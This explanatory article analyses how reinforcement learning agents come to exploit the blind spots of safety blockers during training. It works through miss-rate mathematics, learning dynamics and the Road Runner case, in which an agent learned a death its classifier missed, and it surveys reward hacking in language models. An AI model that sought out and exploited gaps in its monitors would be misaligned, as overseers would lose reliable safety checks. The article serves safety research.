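# How reinforcement learning agents exploit the errors of safety blockers during training

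## What a blocker is and what its miss rate measures

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act and giving it a numerical reward for the results. The agent makes mistakes as it learns, and in some settings even one mistake is unacceptable. One safeguard is a blocker, a person or trained classifier that checks each action the agent proposes and stops catastrophic ones before they take effect. Blockers also make errors, and developers usually measure the error rate once and then treat it as constant, even though the agent keeps changing. If a catastrophic action that the blocker misses earns reward, training pushes the agent towards that action.

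### Why trial and error needs a guard

At each step of training, the agent observes a state *s* (such as the picture on a game screen, or the position and speed of a robot) and takes an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a reward *r*. The agent's policy, π, gives a probability for each action in each state, and the learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts those probabilities to increase total reward. This notation is standard, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it.

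A reinforcement learning agent learns which actions are good by trying them, more or less at random early in training. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues note in their survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that an ordinary agent has to repeat undesired actions to learn which actions bring the most reward. This does little harm in an Atari game, but Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, contrast such games with industrial control systems and with robot helicopters, which may fly into the ground. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object more broadly that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm, often because actions have no permanent effect or because the agent starts afresh after each episode. Without such an assumption, they argue, the problem is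 hopeless for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, since any untried action might be disastrous.

A large negative reward for catastrophes does not solve this problem, because the agent receives it only after the damage is done. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues point out in *Trial without Error* (2017) that a model-free agent (one that learns from experience without building a model of its environment) avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one.

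A fixed rule is enough when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a helicopter whose program overrides the policy and climbs whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. They think it unlikely that anyone could list everything that could go wrong for an agent running a power grid. But a person may still recognise a catastrophe on sight, and a classifier can learn to imitate that person's judgement.

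### What the blocker does when it fires

Saunders and colleagues built their scheme on that idea. At each step, a human overseer sees the current state and the agent's proposed action before the action reaches the environment. A harmless action goes through unchanged. If the action is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe one instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. Every decision is saved as a labelled state-action pair, and a classifier trains on these pairs. Once the classifier does well on examples it has not trained on, it takes over the blocking from the human. The handover is necessary in practice because nobody can watch an agent for 100 million steps.

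Krasowski and colleagues write the replacement rule in a general form:

executed action = *a* if φ(*s*, *a*) = 1, and ψ(*s*) otherwise

Here φ is the safety check, which returns 1 for actions that pass, and ψ supplies the substitute, either a random safe action or the output of a fail-safe controller. Some designs substitute the nearest permitted action instead, and others let the agent choose only from permitted actions. Recent robotics papers call this arrangement a safety filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) filters every action during training and keeps the same filter at deployment. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the filter is learned. It passes an action unchanged if the action satisfies the learned safety constraint. Otherwise, it searches for a close substitute and uses a backup policy if it finds none.

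Replacing the action protects the environment at that moment, while the penalty is meant to make the agent less likely to propose the action again. An agent that is never penalized can keep relying on its blocker indefinitely. *CBF-RL* (2025) provides some evidence of this from an experiment with agents steering around obstacles. Agents trained with a filter, but with no safety term in their reward, did well while the filter was running and markedly worse without it.

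The penalty applies only when the blocker fires. If the blocker misses a catastrophe, the agent is not penalized and still receives whatever reward the environment gives.

### The miss rate and its two factors

A blocker makes a false positive when it stops a harmless action, which slows learning but hurts nobody, and a false negative when it allows a catastrophic one. The provably safe methods that Krasowski and colleagues survey check actions using a model of the environment. These checks may reject safe actions but never pass an unsafe one, a guarantee that a classifier trained on examples lacks.

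Two things have to happen before a catastrophe gets through. The agent must propose one, and the blocker must fail to stop it. So the per-step miss rate *p* is a product:

*p* = attempt rate × false-negative rate

The attempt rate is the share of steps on which the agent proposes a catastrophic action. The false-negative rate is the share of those proposals that the blocker lets through. When Saunders and colleagues trained an agent on the game Pong under human oversight, about one observation in 166 was catastrophic. If a blocker missed one in a thousand of those (an illustrative figure), *p*, the product of the two rates, would be about six in a million.

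Developers estimate the second factor with a held-out test. They train the classifier on part of the labelled data and count how many catastrophes in the rest it fails to flag. The classifier outputs a score, and the blocker stops any action whose score exceeds a threshold. Developers can raise the threshold to block fewer harmless actions, but the blocker may then miss more catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many harmless actions, and raising it only until the agent can learn the task.

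The number of catastrophes in a held-out test limits how low a false-negative rate the test can establish, and catastrophes are often rare. The Pong blocker needed only 120 labelled catastrophes in all. Even if a developer could hold out all 120 and the classifier caught every one, the test would rule out only false-negative rates above about 2.5%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above one in a thousand would take roughly 3,000 catastrophes without a miss, and even that result would apply only to catastrophes drawn from the same source as the test examples.

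### From one step to a whole run

Suppose *p* is the same at every step. The chance of getting through one step without a missed catastrophe is 1 − *p*, the chance of getting through *T* steps is (1 − *p*)^*T*, and so the chance of at least one missed catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

If *p* is one in a million and *T* is a million steps, (1 − *p*)^*T* is about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one missed catastrophe. The chance is about 10% at 100,000 steps and 95% at three million.

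Real training runs can be longer than that. *SAFTER* (2026), a study of robot navigation, allows up to 20.48 million steps per run. Over that many steps, a blocker with a miss rate of one in a million would let through about twenty catastrophes. Keeping the risk below 1% over 100 million steps would require a miss rate of about one in ten billion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) notes that the probability of violating a safety requirement is often one when the length of the run is unlimited, and therefore offers guarantees only for a limited number of steps ahead.

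Plaut and colleagues write the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe as a product of per-step chances, each conditional on no catastrophe so far. By the chain rule of probability, this product is exact whether or not the steps are independent. It reduces to (1 − *p*)^*T* only if every factor is equal, so the formula requires the same conditional chance at each step but does not require independence.

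*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same product and writes each factor as a function of the state and action at that step. It aims to limit the total chance of catastrophe, because a low average risk per step can still add up over a long run. For example, a per-step risk of 1/√*T* shrinks towards zero as the number of steps *T* grows, but it adds up to √*T* expected catastrophes over the run.

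The usual calculation therefore assumes that every step comes from the same distribution, whatever the agent has learned. If *p* comes from a held-out test, the calculation also assumes that the catastrophes the agent proposes late in training resemble the ones in that test. A reinforcement learning agent is supposed to change its behaviour, so there is little reason to expect either assumption to hold.

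### The miss rate as a function of the policy

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied a related problem, in which a program learns to copy an expert. Each policy π produces its own distribution of states, d_π. A copy that errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes over *T* steps when it acts on its own, because one error can lead it into states the expert never showed it. If ε is one in a thousand and *T* is a hundred, the bound is ten expected mistakes, compared with the 0.1 you would get by multiplying the error rate by the number of steps.

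The same notation fits a blocker. Let *C* be the set of catastrophic state-action pairs and let *B*, the blind spot, be those members of *C* that the blocker classifies as safe. Then

attempt rate(π) = the sum of d_π(*s*) π(*a*|*s*) over all pairs in *C*

*p*(π) = the sum of d_π(*s*) π(*a*|*s*) over all pairs in *B*

and the false-negative rate is the second sum divided by the first. Once the blocker's training is over, *B* stays fixed. The weights d_π(*s*) and π(*a*|*s*) do not, and they appear in both sums. So the false-negative rate, which sounds like a property of the blocker, is a property of the blocker and the agent together.

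The penalty is meant to lower the attempt rate, and in the Pong experiment the rate fell from one observation in 166 to about one in 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe. The false-negative rate can change just as much, even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose 99% of the catastrophic actions an agent proposes are of a familiar kind that the blocker always catches, and 1% are of an unfamiliar kind that it misses one time in ten. The false-negative rate is then 0.1%. If the penalties teach the agent to stop proposing the familiar kind, but it proposes the unfamiliar kind as often as before, the attempt rate falls by a factor of 100 and the false-negative rate rises to 10%. Exactly as many catastrophes would get through as at the start, although the log of blocked actions would appear to show a huge improvement.

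Saunders and colleagues write that the blocker's task is "not a standard classification task", because the distribution of state-action pairs shifts as the agent learns. Even with exact knowledge of the risk at each step, a blocker's performance would still depend on the agent's policy. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) gives an example in which the overall chance of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.1. A blocker that checks each state separately allows one action in one state and another in the next, but a policy that takes both exceeds the limit.

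### Shift and exploitation

The distribution can change for reasons unrelated to the blocker's mistakes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe a crash-prediction program that trains on summer data and is then used on snowy roads, a change the program did not cause. *SAFTER* tests this kind of shift deliberately, with obstacle layouts increasingly unlike the training maps, and reports that its filter and policy still worked. Other shifts come from the learner's own behaviour. As a game-playing agent improves, it reaches later levels, where the overseer may never have labelled a frame. Both kinds of distribution shift can create gaps in what a blocker catches. Amodei and colleagues warn that safety checks built on trained models may fail silently when the data differ enough from the models' training data.

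An agent exploits a blocker's blind spot only when the missed catastrophe leads to a higher reward than it would otherwise have received, and the learning algorithm then makes the actions that led there more likely. One way to tell exploitation from reaching a blind spot for other reasons is to ask whether the agent would still go there if the blocker were repaired at that spot. An agent that went to level two for the points there would still go, but an agent whose extra reward depended on the missed catastrophe would no longer have a reason to, as with the Road Runner agent that learned to increase its reward by dying.

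Plain shift doesn't push the agent consistently toward or away from the blind spot, so the miss rate *p*(π) may rise or fall over time. Under exploitation, each success makes the next more likely, and Amodei and colleagues expect an agent that has found an easy source of high reward to keep using it. Saunders and colleagues propose further rounds of human labelling as the distribution starts to move, which is a sensible remedy for plain shift. Against exploitation, the new labels have to cover the particular gap the agent is using, and the agent then keeps searching for gaps in the repaired blocker.

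Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would increase the learner's reward, and say the learner *pursues* it if it actually behaves that way. An agent exploits its blocker only if the incentive to do so is both present and pursued. The researchers built very simple tasks in which a learner could do better by changing its own future inputs, which they did not want it to do. Ordinary learning algorithms mostly did not change their inputs. When the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly copied the best-performing learners, many runs produced learners that did, although performance was measured in the same way. The researchers also caution that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance. An agent that never exploits its blocker may therefore have had nothing to gain from doing so, or it may not yet have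 found an error it could exploit.

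## How training raises the miss rate: a worked example

A simple example that can be solved by hand shows how much reward can change a blocker's miss rate. Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between ordinary play and a route that ends in a catastrophe the blocker classifies as safe. The route gives *D* more reward than ordinary play, and the agent initially takes it with probability *q* = 10^-6. The blocker stops every other catastrophe and never changes.

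The miss rate per episode is then *q*. A developer who assumes it stays constant over 3,000 planned episodes would expect 0.003 misses in total. The numbers are invented, but the update rules below come from real learning algorithms. How long the developer's estimate stays roughly right depends heavily on which rule the agent uses.

### Growth in proportion to the current share

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when it pays more than the policy's average. The simplest version of this is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, which Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare with the updates that reinforcement learning normally uses. With a step size *k*, it reads

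rate of change of *q* = *k* × *q* × (reward of the route − average reward)

The average already includes the route's own contribution, so it exceeds the ordinary reward by *qD*, and the bracket comes to *D*(1 − *q*). Hence

rate of change of *q* = *kD* × *q*(1 − *q*)

This is easier to follow in terms of the odds, *q*/(1 − *q*), because each update multiplies them by the same factor, exp(*kD*). Natural policy gradient, a method that rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities, follows the same rule. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) shows that its update multiplies each action's probability by exp(step size × value), then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to one. The division cancels out of the odds, leaving the factor exp(*kD*).

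If *kD* is 0.01, the odds rise by about 1% per update. The odds must grow a millionfold to go from one in a million to even, which takes ln(10^6)/0.01, or about 1,380 updates. With one episode per update, the expected number of misses after *n* updates is (1/*kD*) × ln(1 + starting odds × exp(*kDn*)), minus a negligible starting term.

| Update | Chance of taking the route | Expected misses so far | Expected misses at the fixed rate |
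|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.015% | 0.015 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 2.2 | 0.001 |
| 1,380 | 50% | 69 | 0.0014 |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 619 | 0.002 |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | about 1,620 | 0.003 |

By update 3,000 the fixed rate is wrong by a factor of more than 500,000. Yet at update 500, a third of the way to even odds, the chance that anyone has seen a miss is about 1.5%. The expected number of misses does not reach one until about update 920.

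### The plain softmax gradient

Many agents learn more slowly than this when an option is rare. A softmax policy keeps a score for each option, exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. The plain policy gradient then moves each score in the direction that raises expected reward. As Hennes and colleagues point out, the size of each move is proportional to the option's own probability, so the score of a rare option barely moves even if the option pays very well. For two options, their equation works out as

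rate of change of *q* = 2*kD* × *q*²(1 − *q*)²

While *q* is small, it grows at a rate proportional to *q* squared. With the same *kD* of 0.01, *q* takes about 50 million updates to rise from one in a million to one half, or 100 million if the policy has a single score instead of two. Under the replicator equation, the same rise takes 1,380 updates. The first doubling, to two in a million, takes half of the total time. Once *q* reaches 1%, it needs only about 5,400 more updates to reach one half.

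A developer might reasonably consider a run safe if it is much shorter than 50 million updates. In a run of 50 million updates, the fixed rate predicts 50 misses by the time *q* reaches one half, but the equation predicts about 740. After that, the agent takes the route in most episodes.

The end point is the same under either rule. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) treats a policy as a mixture of fixed behaviours with softmax weights. It proves that under continuous gradient ascent, the weight on every behaviour that earns less reward than the best one falls to zero. In the constructed case, ordinary play earns less reward, so its weight falls to zero.

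They also trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as "Alice" or "Bob", each about half the time. Alice answered correctly when the question carried label A and refused when it carried label B, while Bob did the opposite. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on label A only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions under the two labels were identical. Changing how often the model used each behaviour it already had was enough to cause this drop. However, both behaviours were common at the start, so the experiment doesn't show how long a rare one would take to become dominant.

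### Learning only from what the agent tries

Both equations assume that every update uses the exact reward of both options, whether or not the agent has tried them. But an agent that learns from experience gets no reinforcement for the route until it first takes it, which happens after an average of about 1/*q* episodes, here a million. The wait varies widely, with a 5% chance that the agent finds the route within the first 51,000 episodes and a 5% chance that it still has not found it after three million.

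What happens next depends on the algorithm. Hennes and colleagues note that an update based on sampled actions is divided by the action's probability, to compensate for how rarely the agent samples it. This cancels the small factor that held back the softmax gradient, but the agent still waits a long time between updates. With the step size used here, one success would raise the odds by only about 2%, and the agent would need around 700 successes to reach a probability of one half.

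A rare success has a much stronger effect under other algorithms. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied language models learning to write code with a common method that samples a group of attempts at each task. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's spread. Suppose one attempt in 16 takes the catastrophic route and the other 15 all earn the ordinary reward. The rare attempt's standardised reward is then √15, or about 3.9, almost however small *D* is, so a slight advantage can affect training nearly as much as a large one. With one such attempt in 64, the standardised reward is about 7.9.

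Larger groups also find the route in fewer updates. At *q* = 10^-6, an agent that makes 16 attempts per update finds it after about 62,500 updates on average, and one that makes 64 attempts finds it after about 15,600. Deng and colleagues saw a similar effect in their 325 training runs, in which the models could get full marks by exploiting loopholes in the tests. When more attempts were sampled per task, exploits could reach half of all attempts at an earlier step.

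### A long quiet stretch, then a rapid rise

A run can therefore look safe for most of its length. Until the agent finds the route, there is nothing to reinforce. After the first successes, growth depends on how often the agent already takes the route, so it starts from almost nothing. Under the replicator equation, the agent's rate of taking the route needs 230 updates to rise from one in a million to one in 100,000, which nobody would notice, and about 290 to rise from 5% to 50%, which changes the whole run. The late rise in deaths in the Road Runner experiment has this general shape.

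*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that hosts model training, describes a small experiment that gives a rough check. A language model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden bonus for using one particular word. A word that appeared in 7.81% of stories before training reached half of them after 11 steps, and a word that started at 1.56% took 18 steps. For words that started above about 1%, each doubling of the starting frequency saved three to five steps, as expected if a word's frequency grows in proportion to its current value.

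Rarer words took longer than that pattern would suggest. One that started at 0.47% needed 44 steps, and "Tuesday", which started at 0.16%, was still just under 50% when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect attributes the extra delay to the search phase, which is plausible, since a word that rare would appear in only about one batch in five. The post's conclusion that no level of rarity is safe goes well beyond the data. The three lowest starting frequencies are what one, two and three appearances in 640 stories would give, so their order could easily be due to chance, and even "Tuesday" was about 1,600 times as common as the route in the constructed case.

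A low starting frequency is also a poor predictor of when exploitation will take over. Deng and colleagues found that a model which exploited more at the start could take substantially longer to reach the halfway mark, and that repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different times. Success on one coding task could also raise the rate of exploitation on others, which has no counterpart in a model with a single route. In one of their environments, the exploit that eventually dominated was hard-coding the answers to the visible tests, which was much rarer at the start than other wrong solutions that happened to pass.

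Developers may not know the starting frequency. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, found that models of the Qwen family learned to exploit coding tests very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. In separate work, EleutherAI tried to estimate an exploit's probability while it was still low, and its estimates early in training were too low by orders of magnitude. Earlier training can also raise the starting frequency without developers noticing. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a stronger model wrote a set of training examples, and 1.2% of them contained cheating that nobody had asked for.

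### A penalty for leaving the starting point

Developers often add a term to the objective that charges the policy for moving away from where it started. The usual charge is *b* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Let *e* be the route's share under the starting policy and *x* its share under the new one. The policy then maximises

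*xD* − *b*[*x* ln(*x*/*e*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *e*))]

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best odds for the route are its starting odds times exp(*D*/*b*). In terms of shares,

share = *e*·exp(*D*/*b*) / (1 − *e* + *e*·exp(*D*/*b*))

If *e* is 10^-4 and *D*/*b* is 12, then exp(12) is about 163,000 and the share is 0.94. So even the optimal policy under the full penalty takes the catastrophic route in 94% of episodes. If *e* is 10^-6 instead, the same penalty gives a share of 0.14.

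The formula has the same form as the replicator result, and a penalty with *D*/*b* = 12 leaves the agent exactly where it would be if training stopped after 1,200 of the updates in the table. A strong enough penalty can hold the route below 1% from a start of 10^-4, but *b* has to be at least about 0.22 times *D*. The developer has to choose *b* without knowing *D*, because *D* is the payoff of a catastrophe that nobody knows the blocker misses. A penalty that large also makes it harder for the agent to learn anything useful whose payoff is similar to *D*.

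### A bound for any change of policy

For agents that make many choices per episode, there is a more general statement. The miss rate is a sum of visit frequencies over the blind spot, so if a new policy visits none of those state-action pairs more than *C* times as often as the old one did, the sum cannot have grown by more than a factor of *C* either:

new miss rate ≤ *C* × old miss rate

Here *C* is the largest ratio of new to old visit frequency. The bound holds for any learning algorithm and any blocker that stays fixed. In the constructed case, the agent goes from taking the route once in a million episodes to taking it nearly every time, so *C* approaches a million and the miss rate grows by exactly that factor.

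*C* can become very large through changes that look modest. Suppose the catastrophic route needs 20 correct moves in a row, and the agent makes each one half the time. It then completes the route about once in a million episodes. If training leads the agent to make every move correctly, it completes the route in every episode, even though each correct move has only become twice as likely.

If the new policy visits a pair in the blind spot that the old one never visited, such as one on a game level the agent had not yet reached, the ratio has no upper limit and the bound gives no protection. A penalty like the one above keeps *C* finite, because the penalty is infinite for any action to which the starting policy gave zero probability. With two options it limits *C* to exp(*D*/*b*), but that limit is 163,000 when *D*/*b* = 12.

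### When the missed catastrophe costs reward

Training can also lower the miss rate. Suppose the missed catastrophe ends the episode early and loses the agent points, so that *kD* is −0.01. Under the replicator equation, the odds then shrink by about 1% per update. After 1,000 updates, the agent takes the route about once in 20 billion episodes. The expected number of misses over 3,000 updates is 0.0001, compared with 0.003 at the fixed rate, so assuming a fixed rate overestimates the misses by a factor of thirty. The overestimate grows with longer training, because the expected total stays at 0.0001 while the fixed-rate total keeps rising.

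It would be unwise to count on the full benefit. With the plain softmax gradient, the decline is as slow as the rise was, and *q* takes 50 million updates to halve. An agent that learns only from experience must also try the missed catastrophe, or a similar one that the blocker penalises, before learning to avoid the missed one. So the fixed rate may be about right for a short run. If *D* is zero, only ordinary distribution shift can change the miss rate.

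*D* can also change during training because it is the difference between two rewards. As an agent gets better at ordinary play, it gives up more reward by taking the route, so a payoff that was positive at the start can turn negative.

### Whether stronger agents exploit more

A blocker with a rewarded blind spot is one way a reward can be misspecified. The agent's reward, after the blocker's penalties, is meant to represent what the designers want, but in the blind spot it doesn't. Earning high reward through such an error is usually called reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that dangerous reward hacking may require quite a sophisticated agent, and that this might be why the problem had received so little study.

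Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments (road traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid), trained agents on each one, and scored the agents on the intended reward. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In some cases they also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations.

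Larger agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the intended one. The intended reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain network size. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which let the more numerous cars on the motorway keep their speed but kept the stopped car from completing its commute. More precise actions also lowered the intended reward in the traffic environment, and longer training eventually lowered it in Riverraid.

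In the other four cases, larger networks did no such harm. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and also scored more points, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane stationary at the start of the level.

Pan and colleagues also computed the correlation between the flawed and the intended reward under two versions of the same agent, one from the first 1% of training and one from the point where it earned the most flawed reward. The correlation was usually still high for the later version, but lower than for the early one. Checking the flawed reward early in training would therefore have made it look more trustworthy than it later was. An early held-out test can make a blocker look better than it is in the same way.

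Newer results are mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that reward hacking appeared only above a threshold of model size in its coding environment, which fits the 2022 pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models of up to 14 billion parameters showed much the same hacking as smaller ones. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker models did considerably worse on the hidden ones. Even the strongest models had some gap between the two scores.

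*SpecBench* is weak evidence about training, because its agents worked on each task without any reinforcement learning, and a program may fail the hidden tests because the model could not write a better one. Still, its result makes sense in terms of the constructed case. A stronger agent can find routes that a weaker one would never reach, and may learn them faster. It is also better at the ordinary task, so it gains less from using such a route. Greater capability could therefore raise or lower the miss rate, and a trend in one environment may not hold in another.

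### Three conditions for exploitation

An agent will exploit a blocker's blind spot if the catastrophe increases the agent's reward, if the agent can find the blind spot by exploring, and if its policy can return there.

How strongly training favors the catastrophe depends on how much reward the agent can earn in other ways. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the model had writing tasks to complete but still earned a bonus for using the hidden word. When the tasks were so hard that the model earned almost nothing from them, the word appeared in half of its responses after 38 steps. With easier tasks, on which it could steadily improve, this took 77 steps. Deng and colleagues found something similar when they changed the order of the coding problems. Exploitation began earlier when the easy problems came first than it did with many other orders, possibly because correct solutions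 to the later, harder problems were too rare to compete with the exploits. A blocker may therefore need the closest monitoring when the agent has stopped improving at its intended task.

Whether an agent that learns from experience ever tries a route depends on how likely the route is at the start and how many episodes the run contains. If the route has a one-in-a-million chance per episode, the agent has only a 0.3% chance of trying it in a run of 3,000 episodes, but will almost certainly try it in a run of ten million. A developer can lower the odds with shorter runs or less exploration, though both also slow down how the agent learns everything else.

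Two blockers can get the same score on a held-out test even if the agent can reliably return to the errors of only one. Suppose the agent ends up *D* better off than in ordinary play when a catastrophic action succeeds, and *D* worse off when it is caught. If one blocker misses 10% of these actions purely at random, an attempt gains *D* one time in ten and loses *D* nine times in ten. That is an average loss of 0.8*D*, so training drives the attempts down. The other blocker catches everything except one recognisable kind of catastrophe, which makes up 10% of the test examples. Its false-negative rate is also 10%, but the agent can choose the missed kind every time and gain the full *D*. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared monitors used during training and found that those with purely random errors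 did as well as or better than real ones of similar or even higher accuracy.

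## Road Runner: the agent that found a death its blocker missed

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues used a blocker while training an agent to play the Atari game Road Runner. The agent rarely died during its first 16 million frames. It then found a way of dying that the blocker missed, and deaths rose nearly to the level of an agent with no blocker.

### The game and the catastrophe

In Road Runner, the player steers a cartoon bird along a desert road while a coyote chases it. *OCAtari* (2023), a set of Atari games adapted for research, describes the rules. The player starts with three lives and loses one if the coyote catches the bird, if a truck or a falling rock hits it, or if it steps on a land mine or runs off a cliff. The player scores points by eating seeds and steel shot and by destroying the coyote.

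Saunders and colleagues treated any death on Level 1 as a catastrophe, a stand-in for something that must never happen. The main danger there is touching the Coyote, and the bird can easily avoid him by running away, so a person can prevent such a death at the last moment without being good at the game. In other games the fatal mistake may come hundreds of frames before the harm, and an overseer who steps in at the last moment would be too late.

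### From human overseer to classifier

Saunders and his co-author Girish Sastry did the blocking themselves. They slowed the game and watched an untrained agent for 4.5 hours, blocking any action that was about to get the bird killed. This produced 20,000 labelled frames.

They then paused the game and trained a convolutional neural network, a type of image classifier, to imitate their decisions. Its input was a colour image of the screen and the agent's proposed action. They weighted the examples so that catastrophic and safe frames counted equally in total. They set the blocking threshold very low at first and raised it until the agent could learn the game. They then restarted the game at normal speed and let the classifier alone block actions for 12 to 24 hours.

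When the Road Runner blocker refused an action, it penalised the agent and made it choose again, rather than substituting another action. Refusing every action would have halted the game, so Saunders and colleagues made the blocker always allow the action that the classifier scored as least dangerous. The agent could therefore die even when the classifier rated all its options as catastrophic.

### Why dying earned points

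In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1. It already knows how to collect points there, and Level 2 takes a long time to master, so at this stage the agent scores more by dying than by moving on. Saunders and colleagues call this the score exploit and describe it as a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the strategy lower the score even though a very different strategy would raise it. They hoped that a blocker that prevented every death on Level 1 would also remove the exploit.

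Here, the *D* from the constructed case is the difference between the points the agent earns by repeating Level 1 and the points it would have earned on Level 2. *D* should shrink as the agent gets better at Level 2. But an agent that keeps dying on Level 1 gets little practice at Level 2, which helps keep *D* from shrinking.

Other researchers had noticed agents exploiting Road Runner. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) lists it among eight Atari games in which an agent can find a score exploit through simple random exploration, but does not describe the exploits. The paper defines a score exploit as a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated objective. According to *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner through an exploit that looks very different from human play.

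The extra points arrive after the death, so the agent learns the exploit only if its algorithm connects the two. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration* notes that some earlier Atari agents treated each life as a separate episode. Such an agent ignores everything that happens after a death, so it has no reason to die for points in its next life.

Agents have learned to die on purpose in other games too. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes an agent that sacrificed lives in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of rooms full of traps, to bypass hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. It did this because losing a life carried no penalty. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 safety rules for Atari games, including one against losing lives, and conjectured that agents that kept the rules would score better. That is plausible for most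 games, but the score exploit is an exception.

### Why a large penalty did not help

Saunders and colleagues also trained a comparison agent that was penalised for catastrophic actions but not blocked from taking them. In Road Runner they set the penalty 15,000 points above the best total score that agents achieved without oversight, so that no later reward could make a penalised death worthwhile. This agent still never stopped dying. At random times it got stuck with a policy that killed it quickly and brought large negative rewards.

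Under a blocker, the agent pays the penalty only for the attempts that the blocker catches. Suppose a death that gets through is worth *G* points, a caught attempt costs *P* points, and the blocker catches this kind of death with probability *c*. The average gain from an attempt is

(1 − *c*)*G* − *cP*

which is positive only if *c* is below *G*/(*G* + *P*). If *G* is 1,000 (an invented figure) and *P* is 15,000, then *c* has to be below one in 16, or about 6%. The penalty would therefore deter the agent from any death that the blocker catches even one time in ten. Making the penalty ten times larger lowers the limit to about 0.7%, but no penalty can lower it to zero.

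A large penalty therefore works well against deaths that the blocker sometimes catches but has no effect on a death that it never catches. The deaths that still increase the agent's reward are those that the blocker almost never catches, so they rarely appear in the log of blocked actions.

### The death in the corner

The blocker kept stopping the usual score exploit throughout the run, but the death rate began to rise after 16 million frames. Saunders and colleagues watched videos of the agent and found that it was moving along the very top of the screen to the top right corner, where it waited for the Coyote to kill it.

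By then the agent had played 800 times as many frames as the overseers had labelled. A developer who ended the test at 15 million frames would have recorded a low death rate and might have approved the blocker.

Saunders and colleagues rechecked the labels on the 20,000 training frames for mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the classifier. The average death rate then fell by a factor of 20.

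| Oversight | Deaths per frame | Average frames per death |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 |
| First blocker | 0.002 | 500 |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

The first blocker's figure of 0.002 deaths per frame is an average over a run in which the death rate changed. If the agent hardly died at first and later died about once every 200 frames, it must have spent roughly 40% of the run using the exploit. The average is therefore much higher than the early death rate and much lower than the later one.

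Even the retrained blocker let through about 100 deaths per million frames, when the aim was none. The same scheme prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simpler.

### Reward and deaths rising together

Saunders and colleagues plotted the agent's reward and death rate during the run with the first blocker. The death rate spiked a few times before the agent learned the exploit, so the blocker had other gaps. But reward fell during these spikes, so the researchers do not count them as a score exploit. Training discourages deaths that lower reward, and the spikes did not last. The corner death earned reward, and the agent kept using it.

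Developers could watch for reward and catastrophes rising together as a warning sign. The replicator equation shows why this makes sense. If *q* is the share of episodes in which the agent takes a missed catastrophic route, the equation can also be written as

rate of change of *q* = *k* × covariance between taking the route and the episode's reward

The covariance is positive when episodes with the missed catastrophe score more on average than the others. Suppose the agent dies this way in 50 of 1,000 episodes. If those 50 average 1,200 points and the rest average 1,000, the covariance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 200, or 9.5, and training makes the deaths more common. If the 50 average 700 points instead, the covariance is about −14, and training makes the deaths rarer.

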